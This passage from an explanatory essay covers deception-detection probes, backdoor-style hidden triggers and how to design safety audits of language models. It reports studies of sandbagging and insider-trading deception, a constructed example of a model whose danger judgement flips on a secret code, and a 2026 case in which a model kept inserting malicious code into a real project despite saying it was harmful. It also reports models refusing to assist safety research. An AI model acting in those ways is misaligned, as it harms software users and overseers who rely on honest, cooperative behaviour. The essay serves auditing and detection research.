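3. They tried harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of them.

The first two results together show that the form of a request strongly affected the classifiers, since both versions were harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers detect superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. This is a sound conclusion about the classifiers, but the models may still represent harmfulness. The training examples did not separate harm from form, just as the invented examples did not separate deception from playing a character.

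The very low detection rates may partly reflect the choice of threshold. Each unfamiliar set contained only harmful requests, so the rate depends on the classifier's threshold for calling a request harmful. If all the scores shifted on the new datasets, a classifier could miss every harmful request and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. An AUC computed on new harmful and harmless requests together would show whether the ranking had failed or only the threshold.

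### What stands in for deceptive intent

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request, because it depends on what the speaker is trying to do. A false statement can be an honest mistake, and a true one can mislead. A set of deceptive and honest examples usually differs in several other ways, and a classifier could learn any of them:

- **Truth.** Most lies are false, so the classifier may detect false statements.
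- **Topic.** If the deceptive examples concern insider trading and the honest ones concern geography, the classifier may detect finance.
- **Instruction wording.** Researchers often obtain lies by asking for them, so the classifier may detect the request.
- **Speaking role.** The model may lie as a fictional character or a company's spokesperson, so the classifier may detect that it is playing a part.

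Early work trained classifiers on true and false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that later researchers found one such classifier misclassified the negations of statements from its own training data. Another design removes the difference in content by giving the model the same factual statement as its response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A classifier then learns to distinguish the two conditions using the model's activity during the response. Its input excludes the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false.

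This design controls for truth and topic, but the instruction wording and the role still differ between the two conditions. To test how much the choice of instructions matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 classifiers on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC (71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B), the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%.

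These shares depend on how much each factor varied. The sets of facts were all short statements with similar purposes, while the instructions ranged widely, so the result doesn't show that training content is generally unimportant. Still, the choice of instructions had the most influence in this design, and an auditor who copies one standard pair has already made that choice.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting classifiers on ten datasets of responses that the model had generated itself. For each dataset they compared the standard pair with whichever of the specific pairs worked best:

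| Test responses | AUC, standard pair | AUC, best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model must convince someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

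The classifier trained with the standard pair scored below chance on lies about known facts, so it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. In one example that suggests why, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard classifier flagged the answer as deceptive, while a classifier trained with instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard classifier may respond to whether an answer is appropriate for the role. The standard classifier also flagged many innocent pieces of fiction.

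The last column is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair after seeing the test scores. When they chose a single pair using a few examples from three of the datasets, the average was only 0.721. They also tested whether the kind of deception predicts the right pair, using generated examples of each of the 16 kinds. The matching classifier was among the top three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard pair in 12. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably.

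Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these classifiers detect deceptive intent, that it comes in several varieties, and that organisations should train a classifier for the variety that worries them. The evidence for several varieties is good, although there are fewer than the 16 named. Scores from the classifiers for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85, so these six probably detect much the same thing.

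The evidence that the classifier detects intent is weaker. Changing the facts made little difference, but that result is equally consistent with the classifier detecting the assigned role or the wording of the instructions.

### When a classifier works on new data

If a classifier fails on new examples, the model may not represent the concept there, or the classifier may have learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, designed an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations. They trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's responses in role-playing scenarios and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider trading datasets, one where the model could hide the trade in a report and one where it had to confirm what it had done.

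The 100 principal components of the role-playing data are the directions along which the model's activity varied most. A classifier trained on the new kind of deception using only these components reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.95. So the components contained the necessary information, but the original classifier had weighted them badly.

Next, they looked for a smaller set of components that would make the role-playing classifier work elsewhere. Starting from none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUC on some of the new examples, and then tested on the rest. The weights still came only from role-playing data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough:

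| Classifier | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all activity | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row needs labelled examples of the new deception, which an auditor may not have. For the second row, Yoo and Skapars used the naming procedure to filter the components. For each component, a language model read the eight role-playing examples with the highest activation and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap to the third row for the insider trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging.

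The components that the original classifier weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activity. They seemed to encode surface details of the role-playing scenarios, while the useful components seemed to encode a more abstract contrast. But these descriptions came only from role-playing examples, so they might not hold on other data, as with BERT's unit 221. The study also covers only one model and one source of training data.

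On the third dataset, confirming insider trading, the ordinary role-playing classifier did well without any special selection. It reached 0.874, close to the 0.950 of a classifier trained on that dataset. Natarajan and colleagues' standard pair did almost perfectly on the game of convincing someone of a lie, where the model was explicitly told to lie, as in training. It did badly when the pressure to lie came from a role. Classifiers seem to transfer best when the new examples differ from one another in the same way as the training examples did, even if the subject is new.

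How well a probe works also depends on the model. Earlier researchers had reported AUCs above 0.96 on sandbagging and insider trading with the same standard instructions, but Natarajan and colleagues got 0.518 on sandbagging with Gemma 2 9B. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych similarly found in *Dive into the Chasm* that the gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar topics varied considerably between language models. An auditor therefore can't assume that training examples that worked on one model will work on another.

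Replacing the classifier with sparse autoencoder latents doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether activation classifiers and sparse autoencoder latents could recognise questions that a model can answer. The classifiers did better on familiar kinds of question, and the latents transferred inconsistently to new ones.

A classifier can still be useful for a narrow purpose. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language model that began to comply with some harmful requests after a late stage of training. Goodfire used activation classifiers to find the training examples responsible, then removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. The classifiers only had to work for one known behaviour and one training set. Retraining also tested them without relying on labels,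 because removing irrelevant examples would probably not have had that effect.

### Negations, matched pairs and held-out families

Negation is an easy way to test whether a classifier detects truth. The researcher writes four versions of each statement, such as "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France", "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". The first and last are true. A classifier that detects familiar combinations of words will give both sentences about France high scores, and one that detects negation will group the two sentences containing "not". To test a deception classifier, the researcher can instruct the model never to lie. If the classifier still flags the response, it is probably reacting to the word "lie" in the instruction.

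Matched pairs extend this to other features. In the first kind, the two responses differ in deceptive intent and are otherwise as similar as possible. In the second, the intent stays the same and something irrelevant changes, such as the topic or the role. The researcher needs both kinds. In the invented example, the deceptive response scored higher than the honest one in every pair with the same role (10 against 8, and −8 against −10), so the first kind alone would have given a perfect result. The problem appears only with the second kind, because changing the role moved the score by 18 points, while changing the intent moved it by 2.

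The third check holds out whole families of examples. A family is a group with a common origin, such as one dataset, one template or one kind of deception. If a researcher splits the examples at random, near-copies end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can succeed by recognising the template. Wang and colleagues' accuracy of 98% came from a random split of this kind. The stricter procedure is:

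1. Divide the labelled examples into families, including honest fiction, honest role-play and honest mistakes.
2. Leave out one family and train the classifier on the rest.
3. Choose the layer, the instructions and the threshold without looking at the family left out.
4. Record the AUC on that family, and the rates of missed deception and false alarms at the chosen threshold. If the family contains only honest responses, record the false alarms alone.
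5. Repeat for every family and report each result separately.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Natarajan and colleagues chose their best single pair of instructions using examples from three of the ten test datasets. They never reused those examples, but the improvement from 0.689 to 0.721 is still not entirely a result on unfamiliar families.

Reporting results separately for each family of inputs also helps an auditor describe the classifier accurately. Suppose it detects lies in four families with an AUC above 0.9, but has an AUC of 0.55 on sandbagging and flags half of the honest fiction. An average would hide the last two results. The auditor could describe the classifier as a detector of explicit lies in factual answers, and would need other evidence about sandbagging.

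## Judging whether agreement extends to untested inputs

An auditor who describes a classifier as a detector of explicit lies in factual answers expects it to recognise lies that nobody has tested. A claim that a model shares a reference's concept goes beyond the evidence in the same way. It covers a target population, such as every request that users might send, and the probe set is only a small part of that population. Getting from the probe set to the target population takes three premises:

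1. The model agrees with the reference on the probe set.
2. The probe set represents the target population.
3. Whatever makes the two systems agree on the probe set also makes them agree on the rest of the target population.

If all three are true, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the model shares the concept throughout the target population. The researcher can check agreement on the probe set directly. If the probe inputs are a random sample, the researcher can also estimate an upper limit on how often the systems disagree, without knowing why they agree. The cause of the agreement matters for inputs that such a sample would miss.

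### Defining disagreement for one input

RSA and CKA scores describe whole sets of inputs, so they can't show how often two systems disagree. For that, the researcher needs a rule that gives a verdict on each input. One option is to choose some labelled landmark inputs in advance. For each new input $x$, the researcher notes the label of the closest landmark in the model, $c_f(x)$, and in the reference, $c_g(x)$. Then

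$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_f(x)\neq c_g(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_P=\sum_x P(x)\,d(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of drawing input $x$ from population $P$, and $R_P$ is the disagreement rate. Because the landmarks stay the same, the verdict on one input does not depend on the other inputs in the sample.

The rule determines what counts as agreement. The two invented systems described earlier had a CKA of 0.99, and both separated cats from trucks, although one otherwise registered only size and the other only colour. They never disagree if the landmarks carry only the labels "cat" and "truck", but they disagree on all eight photographs if the rule is to pick the closest other photograph.

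### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ inputs at random and finds no disagreement. If the true rate is $p$, this result has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this limit to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

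If 1,000 sampled inputs produce no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 0.3% or higher, at least 95% of such samples would contain a disagreement. One disagreement raises the upper limit to 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%. Even a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 disagreements in a million requests.

The limit also depends on how well the researcher can detect a disagreement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, when a trial reports no harms, how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If a researcher's rule detects only one in five disagreements, the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The draws must also be independent. If 1,000 requests came from 40 templates, and the verdict is always the same within a template, the sample is effectively 40 draws and the limit is about 7%.

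### When the new inputs differ from the tested ones

A model may later face a population $Q$ that differs from the tested population $P$. If no input is more than $w$ times as likely in $Q$ as in $P$, then

$$R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,d(x)\ \le\ w\sum_x P(x)\,d(x)=w\,R_P,$$

and the limit becomes $3w/n$. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the tested requests and 50% of the requests from a new group of users, who otherwise ask the same kinds of question. Each chemistry request is then 50 times as likely as before, so the limit for 1,000 draws is 15%. It is this high because only about ten of the tested requests concerned chemistry. Bringing it back to 0.3% would take 50,000 draws from the old population, or 1,000 from the new one.

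There is no bound where the new population contains inputs that the old one could never produce. If such inputs make up a share $s$ of the new population, the systems might disagree on all of them, and the limit for the whole population is

$$s+(1-s)\frac{3w}{n},$$

where $w$ now applies only to the remaining inputs. If 10% of the inputs are new in this sense and the rest are as before, the limit is 10.3%, and no number of draws from the old population can bring it below 10%. This is a practical concern, since scores often changed when researchers moved from one image dataset to another.

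Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse. Suppose the model and the reference disagree on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests, and an attacker finds these and sends only those. Then $w$ is 100,000, and the formula gives a limit far above 100%, so the limit doesn't rule out any level of disagreement.

Rare conditions cause trouble even when the population stays the same. A condition that occurs in one request in a million appears in 1,000 draws with probability

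$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.1\%.$$

In a billion requests it would appear about 1,000 times. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about three million draws.

Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from failures that come in degrees. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method relies on the tested queries to reveal the trend. If a failure occurs only when a request contains a particular code, queries without the code would show no sign of it.

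### Two systems that no score can separate

Such a failure is easy to construct. Let the reference $g$ represent each request by two numbers, its danger $h$ and its topic $t$. Let $T$ be the set of all requests that contain one particular ten-digit code. The model $f$ copies the reference except on $T$, where it reverses the danger:

$$g(x)=\big(h(x),\,t(x)\big),\qquad f(x)=\begin{cases}\big(h(x),\,t(x)\big) & \text{if } x\notin T\\ \big(-h(x),\,t(x)\big) & \text{if } x\in T.\end{cases}$$

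If no probe input contains the code, then $f(P)=g(P)$, where $P$ is now the probe set. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are therefore all 1, just as they would be if the reference were compared with itself. An activation classifier trained on these inputs would also be identical for both systems. However, when requests contain the code, the model represents the most dangerous requests as the most harmless.

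A more sophisticated score wouldn't help, because it would be computed from the same two identical tables of activity. To tell the systems apart, the researcher needs an input from $T$ or a different kind of evidence, such as the model's weights or training data.

A model can match the reference on every tested input and disagree elsewhere even without a hidden switch. Suppose the reference responds to a request of severity $x$ with the value $x$, and the model responds with $x+(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. Both give 1, 2 and 3 for severities of 1, 2 and 3. At severity 4, the reference gives 4 and the model gives 10. They also disagree between the tested values. At severity 1.5, the reference gives 1.5 and the model gives about 1.88.

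These examples prove only that such models are possible. How likely they are depends on how models come to agree with a reference.

### Shared training and simple rules

Two systems that learn the same task from similar data face similar constraints. *Representation biases* suggests that their representations could converge because some solutions are easier to compute, some produce the required behaviour, and some are easier to learn. If such constraints cause the agreement on the probe set, they should also produce agreement on untested inputs that resemble the training data. The evidence on the Platonic representation hypothesis fits this explanation for broad groups of inputs, but much less well for fine distinctions.

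Training doesn't directly constrain how a model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data, so even models with the same design can behave differently there. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence review earlier studies of whether different learners form the same concepts. Image networks often contained similar circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. But different training runs of BERT generalised differently on later tasks, and networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

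Simplicity is another reason to expect agreement to extend to untested inputs. A model that applies one rule everywhere is simpler than one that makes an exception for a ten-digit code. Suppose that each additional bit needed to describe a rule halves its initial probability. Specifying a ten-digit code takes about 33 bits, so a rule with that particular exception is roughly ten billion times less likely than the plain rule.

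However, there are ten billion possible codes, and adding their probabilities together cancels the penalty for specifying the code, leaving only the penalty for including a switch. Simplicity is therefore strong evidence against any particular exception but much weaker evidence against there being some exception. A preference for simplicity may also favour the wrong rule, because the wording of a request may be easier to learn than its danger, and a model that relied on wording would need no exceptions.

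### Features that leave little trace in the activity

Systems may also converge mainly on the features that are easiest to learn. *Representation biases* describes an experiment in which Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of binary values. One answer depended on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network answered both questions perfectly on held-out inputs. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the answers, and the hard one for only about 5%.

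As with the cats and trucks, two systems could therefore have a linear CKA of about 0.99 even if they shared only the easy feature.

The imbalance also distorted RSA. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one and very different from networks trained on only the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard questions sometimes looked more similar to networks trained on easier questions than to one another.

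Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons. Networks usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different distances. For example, suppose two invented networks both report whether exactly one of two inputs is on:

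| Inputs | Network A's two units | Network B's two units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the first on | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Only the second on | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both on | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Network A adds its two units to get the answer, and network B subtracts its second unit from its first. The two networks always give the same answer, but A gives the same pattern to "both off" and "both on", which are the furthest apart in B, and B gives the same pattern to the two inputs that are furthest apart in A. The other four distances are all 1 in both networks, so RSA with Spearman's correlation is −1.

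Two systems can get a high score because they share easy features, yet differ on a harder one that matters for unusual inputs. If danger is harder to compute than topic, a model could arrange requests by topic as people do and still judge danger differently. A low score also doesn't prove that the systems compute different things.

*Representation biases* argues that switching to another measure is not a reliable solution, because many of a network's directions are just noise and a measure that ignored variance would count them all. It recommends studying a system's behaviour as completely as possible, over varied settings. If the features found so far do not explain some of that behaviour, there are more to find.

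### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a reason for agreement that doesn't depend on similar training. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself leads different learners to the same useful concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims:

- A short summary of a system usually contains almost everything about it that matters far away.
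- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought.
- A wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. Any learner that has to make this prediction has a reason to represent the angle. If a model and a person share a concept because it helps both of them make such predictions, they should also agree about gears that neither has seen.

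Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must carry over between learners. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses an internal concept, $\Lambda^A$ or $\Lambda^B$, that fully explains the connection between the parts. Once Bob knows the value of his concept, for example, $X_1$ tells him nothing more about $X_2$. If either part alone is also enough to determine Alice's concept, then Bob's concept determines it too:

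$$H(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda^A\mid X_2)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)=0.$$

Here $H(\cdot\mid\cdot)$ is the uncertainty remaining about the first quantity once the second is known. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets the conditions, because one can estimate it from any region, and distant regions have little else in common.

In the proof, Bob's concept must contain anything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, because it explains their whole connection. This includes Alice's concept, since each part determines it. Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part determines her concept, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his concept.

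The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell show that knowing the coin's bias, which explains the connection between the batches, must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

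A researcher can use the theorem to infer agreement about concepts from agreement about predictions. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible value of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a probe set can't establish that. To judge agreement on untested inputs, the researcher needs another reason to believe that the predictions agree.

Erik and colleagues identify further gaps in the theory as it stood in 2023. One system's concept may determine another's in principle even if the translation is too hard to compute, as with a code that nobody can break. The result can also depend on how one divides the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each reveals which side the other is on. Describing the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them can remove this redundancy. Erik and colleagues also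 note that the project had not yet produced major experimental tests.

The natural abstraction hypothesis probably applies better to some concepts than to others. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader considers it more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because human ideas of justice also depend on evolved social instincts. Another points out that training on images with English captions rewards a model for learning the concepts of English speakers. Such a model may therefore agree with people because of the captions, in which case the agreement need not extend to subjects that people rarely describe.

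### Interventions that test the cause of agreement

Comparing recorded activity does not show what causes the agreement. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić argues that this holds even where RSA has found a match, because correlation distance and Euclidean distance pick out different types of mechanism. Without a reason to consider one of them more relevant to object recognition, a high score does not identify the mechanism.

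Researchers can sometimes show that agreement has different causes without testing new inputs. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the pattern of alignment between one brain region and all the others was very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it. Models with practically equal scores on the ordinary comparison differed sharply in how well they reproduced this pattern.

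Interventions provide more direct evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks one component of a model's activity represents danger and makes the model refuse. The researcher can record that component when the model is asked how to make a bomb, then insert it when the model is asked how to make bread. If the model then refuses the bread request, the component affects refusal. If it answers as usual, the component may only accompany dangerous requests.

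*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a formal condition for a simple causal account $C$ to describe a network $N$. Let $i$ be an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ the corresponding intervention on the simple account, and let $\tau$ translate the network's states into the terms of that account. Then the condition is

$$\tau\big(i(N)\big)=\omega(i)(C)\quad\text{for every intervention } i \text{ that has a counterpart in } C.$$

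In the example, $C$ might be the account that a request's danger determines whether the model refuses. Inserting the danger component into the network should then have the same effect as changing "harmless" to "dangerous" in $C$. If a model and a reference both satisfy this condition for the same account, that is much stronger evidence that they agree for the same reason.

In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a neural network to design images that would control neurons in V4 of macaques. Some images drove a chosen site beyond its usual maximum, and others were meant to activate one site while keeping the rest quiet. The method partly worked, which shows that the network's predictions extend to some very unusual images. But Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, point out that the experiment did not trace how the neurons affect recognition, and that driving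 neurons beyond their normal range may not reveal how they usually work.

In 2022, Sexton and Love worked in the other direction, using a fitted linear mapping to translate brain activity into the format of a network layer. They then replaced the layer's own activity with the translated activity. The network could still recognise objects, so the brain activity contained information relevant to the task. This test depends on the quality of the mapping, and it measures only the network's label.

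The two studies also imply different matches between network layers and brain areas. Bashivan and colleagues used the usual mapping, in which early layers match early visual areas and later layers match later areas. Sexton and Love found that late layers were the best match for every area they tested. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations but may leave more than one.

Researchers can try only some interventions, and they usually choose targets based on activity on the probe inputs. *Representation biases* warns that this favours already prominent features. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm others that normally contribute, so that the targeted feature looks like the only cause.

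Inserting the danger component into ordinary requests would have the same effect in the model with the ten-digit code as in the reference, so this intervention would not distinguish them. Turning on the switch directly would reveal the difference, even without the code in the request. But the switch is off for every probe input, so the researcher could not find it by looking for activity that varies and would need another method.

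### The objection that all induction has this problem

One could object that no finite set of observations rules out an exception. Doctors prescribe drugs to people who were not in any trial, and most people consider this reasonable. Holding comparisons between a model and a reference to a stricter standard would seem to make it impossible to learn from experience.

Certainty is too much to ask, but doctors have more than the trial results to go on. They know that new patients have largely the same physiology as the participants, and they often know something about how the drug works. Researchers who compare a network with a brain, or with a network trained differently, usually have much less knowledge of this kind, since they are often trying to find out whether the two systems work alike.

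Background knowledge also determines how much the same test results are worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% probability that a model relies on the wording of requests, while the reference relies on their danger. After 1,000 random draws with no disagreement, the probability depends on how often wording and danger would lead to different verdicts:

| How often the verdicts would differ | Probability that the model relies on wording |
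|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | about 0.0005% |
| 1 request in 1,000 | about 4% |
| 1 request in 1,000,000 | about 10% |

In the last row, the test barely changes the probability, so the auditor's conclusion depends almost entirely on the reasons for the original 10%. Arguments from shared training, natural abstractions and simplicity are reasons to raise or lower that starting probability.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating such knowledge openly when an event has not yet occurred. Starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 1,000 draws without a disagreement, one common choice estimates the rate at 0.10% and another at 0.05%. The paper concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later.

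### References that err or have no answer

The discussion so far assumes that the reference is correct, but a model that agrees with an unreliable reference makes the same mistakes. For a yes-or-no judgement, let $e$ be the share of the target population that the reference gets wrong and $p$ the share on which the model disagrees with it. If $e+p$ is at most 1, the model's own error rate lies between $|e-p|$ and $e+p$. For example, if people misjudge 5% of requests and the model disagrees with them on 0.3%, the model misjudges between 4.7% and 5.3%. To find out whether the model is more accurate than people, someone has to examine the disagreements and decide which judgement was right.

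The reference must also be reliable on the target population. People may judge ordinary requests well but miss the danger in a technical chemistry question. An earlier model may have behaved well for years because nobody gave it the kind of input the new model will face. In these cases, even perfect agreement on untested inputs would not justify trusting the new model.

People may not share a single concept that could serve as the reference. *Representation biases* cites brain recordings of people understanding language, in which individuals shared only a few dimensions. Most of the variation consistent within a person was not shared with others. A claim about the shared dimensions would be safer than one about human understanding in general.

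Sometimes the reference does not determine the right answer for a new input. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights, and the law eventually changed so that they could not. Comparing answers with the old concept could not have established the right one for aeroplanes, because people still had to decide how the concept should apply.

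A similarity score can hide this problem because it can be computed for any inputs that produce activity, including meaningless ones. Language models had an RSA score of 0.31 with one another on lists of invented words. When people provide the reference judgments, the researcher can let them answer that a concept doesn't apply or that they can't tell. Inputs that receive those answers should be counted separately, because there is no judgment for the model to agree or disagree with.

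A concept may also be missing from a reference because it was never needed there. In the same discussion, Wentworth gives the example of a tribe on a tropical island that has never encountered snow. Wentworth expects minds that use a natural concept to mean the same thing by it, but doesn't expect every mind to use every concept. Another commenter notes that some ancient cultures had no number zero, and that people today may lack concepts that a more capable AI would use. A comparison with human judgements could then find agreement on every concept that people have, without revealing the model's other concepts or how they affect its behaviour.

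## Designing probe inputs for a safety audit

A safety audit has to support a decision, such as whether to release a model, before anyone has seen most of the inputs the model will receive. The auditor therefore needs probe inputs that would expose a serious failure if there were one. The steps below are in order, each with a sign that someone has skipped it. Together they are a proposal, but experiments or mathematics support many of them.

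| Step | Sign that someone skipped it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, the reference and the target population | The report calls the model safe without naming the inputs covered | Proposal |
| 2. Divide the inputs into strata | Nobody can tell which kind of input lowered the score | Experiments in which scores changed with the kind of input |
| 3. Size each stratum by the rarest failure it must catch | "No failures found", with no count of opportunities | Probability theory |
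| 4. Hold out whole families of inputs | Scores fall when someone else writes the inputs | Experiments with activation classifiers |
| 5. Run two controls | Nobody knows whether 0.86 is low, or whether the set could have revealed a failure | Experiments for planted differences; for retrained copies, mostly a proposal |
| 6. Search for disagreements | Users soon find failures that the audit missed | Experiments on comparing models, fewer on audits |
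| 7. Check whether the model recognises the inputs as tests | The model behaves better in the audit than in use | Measurements of recognition, but only partial remedies |
| 8. Report every stratum and the worst one | The report gives a single average | Arithmetic |

Most published audits score a model's behavior, not its internal representations. Both kinds of audit depend on the choice of inputs, so much of the evidence about inputs applies to both.

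### Writing down the claim

The auditor starts with a claim that the results could prove false. In an invented audit, a company wants to replace an earlier chatbot model with a new one, and the auditor writes:

- Claim: the new model sorts inputs into harmless, doubtful and dangerous as the earlier model does.
- Reference: the earlier model, whose verdicts human reviewers have checked for two years.
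- Target population: all the requests and agent tasks that the company expects next year, in every language it supports, including attempts at misuse.

For each model, an input gets the label of the nearest landmark at a fixed layer. The score is the share of inputs that get the same label in both models. If the three labels are equally common, guessing would score about 0.33.

Writing this down first prevents the auditor from later narrowing the target population to the inputs that went well. It can also reveal a gap in the reference. If the reviewers checked only English verdicts, a disagreement about a request in Swahili could be the earlier model's mistake, so the auditor also needs reviewers who speak Swahili.

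### Choosing the strata

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends making the set of inputs as diverse as possible, ideally with both natural inputs and controlled ones that separate features which usually occur together. It also recommends testing on held-out categories and looking for inputs on which models disagree. One of its examples shows why controlled inputs are not enough. Researchers first studied the retina with simple bars and gratings, but some retinal neurons respond to an object moving against a moving background, which those patterns did not contain. The paper's advice draws on experiments in neuroscience and machine learning, not on tests of safety audits.

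A safety audit can reasonably start with five strata of probe inputs. The first, a random sample of ordinary use, is the only one that directly estimates how often the models disagree from day to day. That sample will contain few dangerous requests, so the second stratum collects situations in which the concept matters for safety. The third consists of matched pairs that differ only in that concept, such as two equally polite chemistry questions, only one of which is dangerous. The fourth consists of long agent tasks, and the fifth of inputs in unfamiliar languages or formats.

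Long agent tasks need their own stratum because a model's answers to questions can differ from its actions. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools. They had the model resume its task from a summary of its earlier work, and added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four pieces added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. An auditor who only asked questions would have concluded that the model recognised the harm, but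 would have missed that it would attack anyway.

Within a stratum, the auditor can vary each feature of a situation independently of the others. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to test whether models would sabotage safety research. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and simulates the tools for the model under test. Their scenarios varied the research's goal and method, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether that model worked alone. They found no sabotage, but two of the four models often refused to help. Varying these factors independently let them trace the refusals mainly to the goal of the research. Whether the research would change the tested model made no overall difference.

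They also had to check their scoring. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but human reviewers found that all of them were false alarms.

### How many inputs each stratum needs

If a failure affects a share $p$ of inputs, about $3/p$ random inputs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor can work out $p$ from the harm the company could tolerate. If the company expects 100,000 long agent tasks a year and could tolerate at most 100 harmful ones, the auditor needs about 3,000 tasks in this stratum to have that chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. If the budget allows only 300 and the auditor finds no failure, there could still be up to 1,000 harmful tasks a year.

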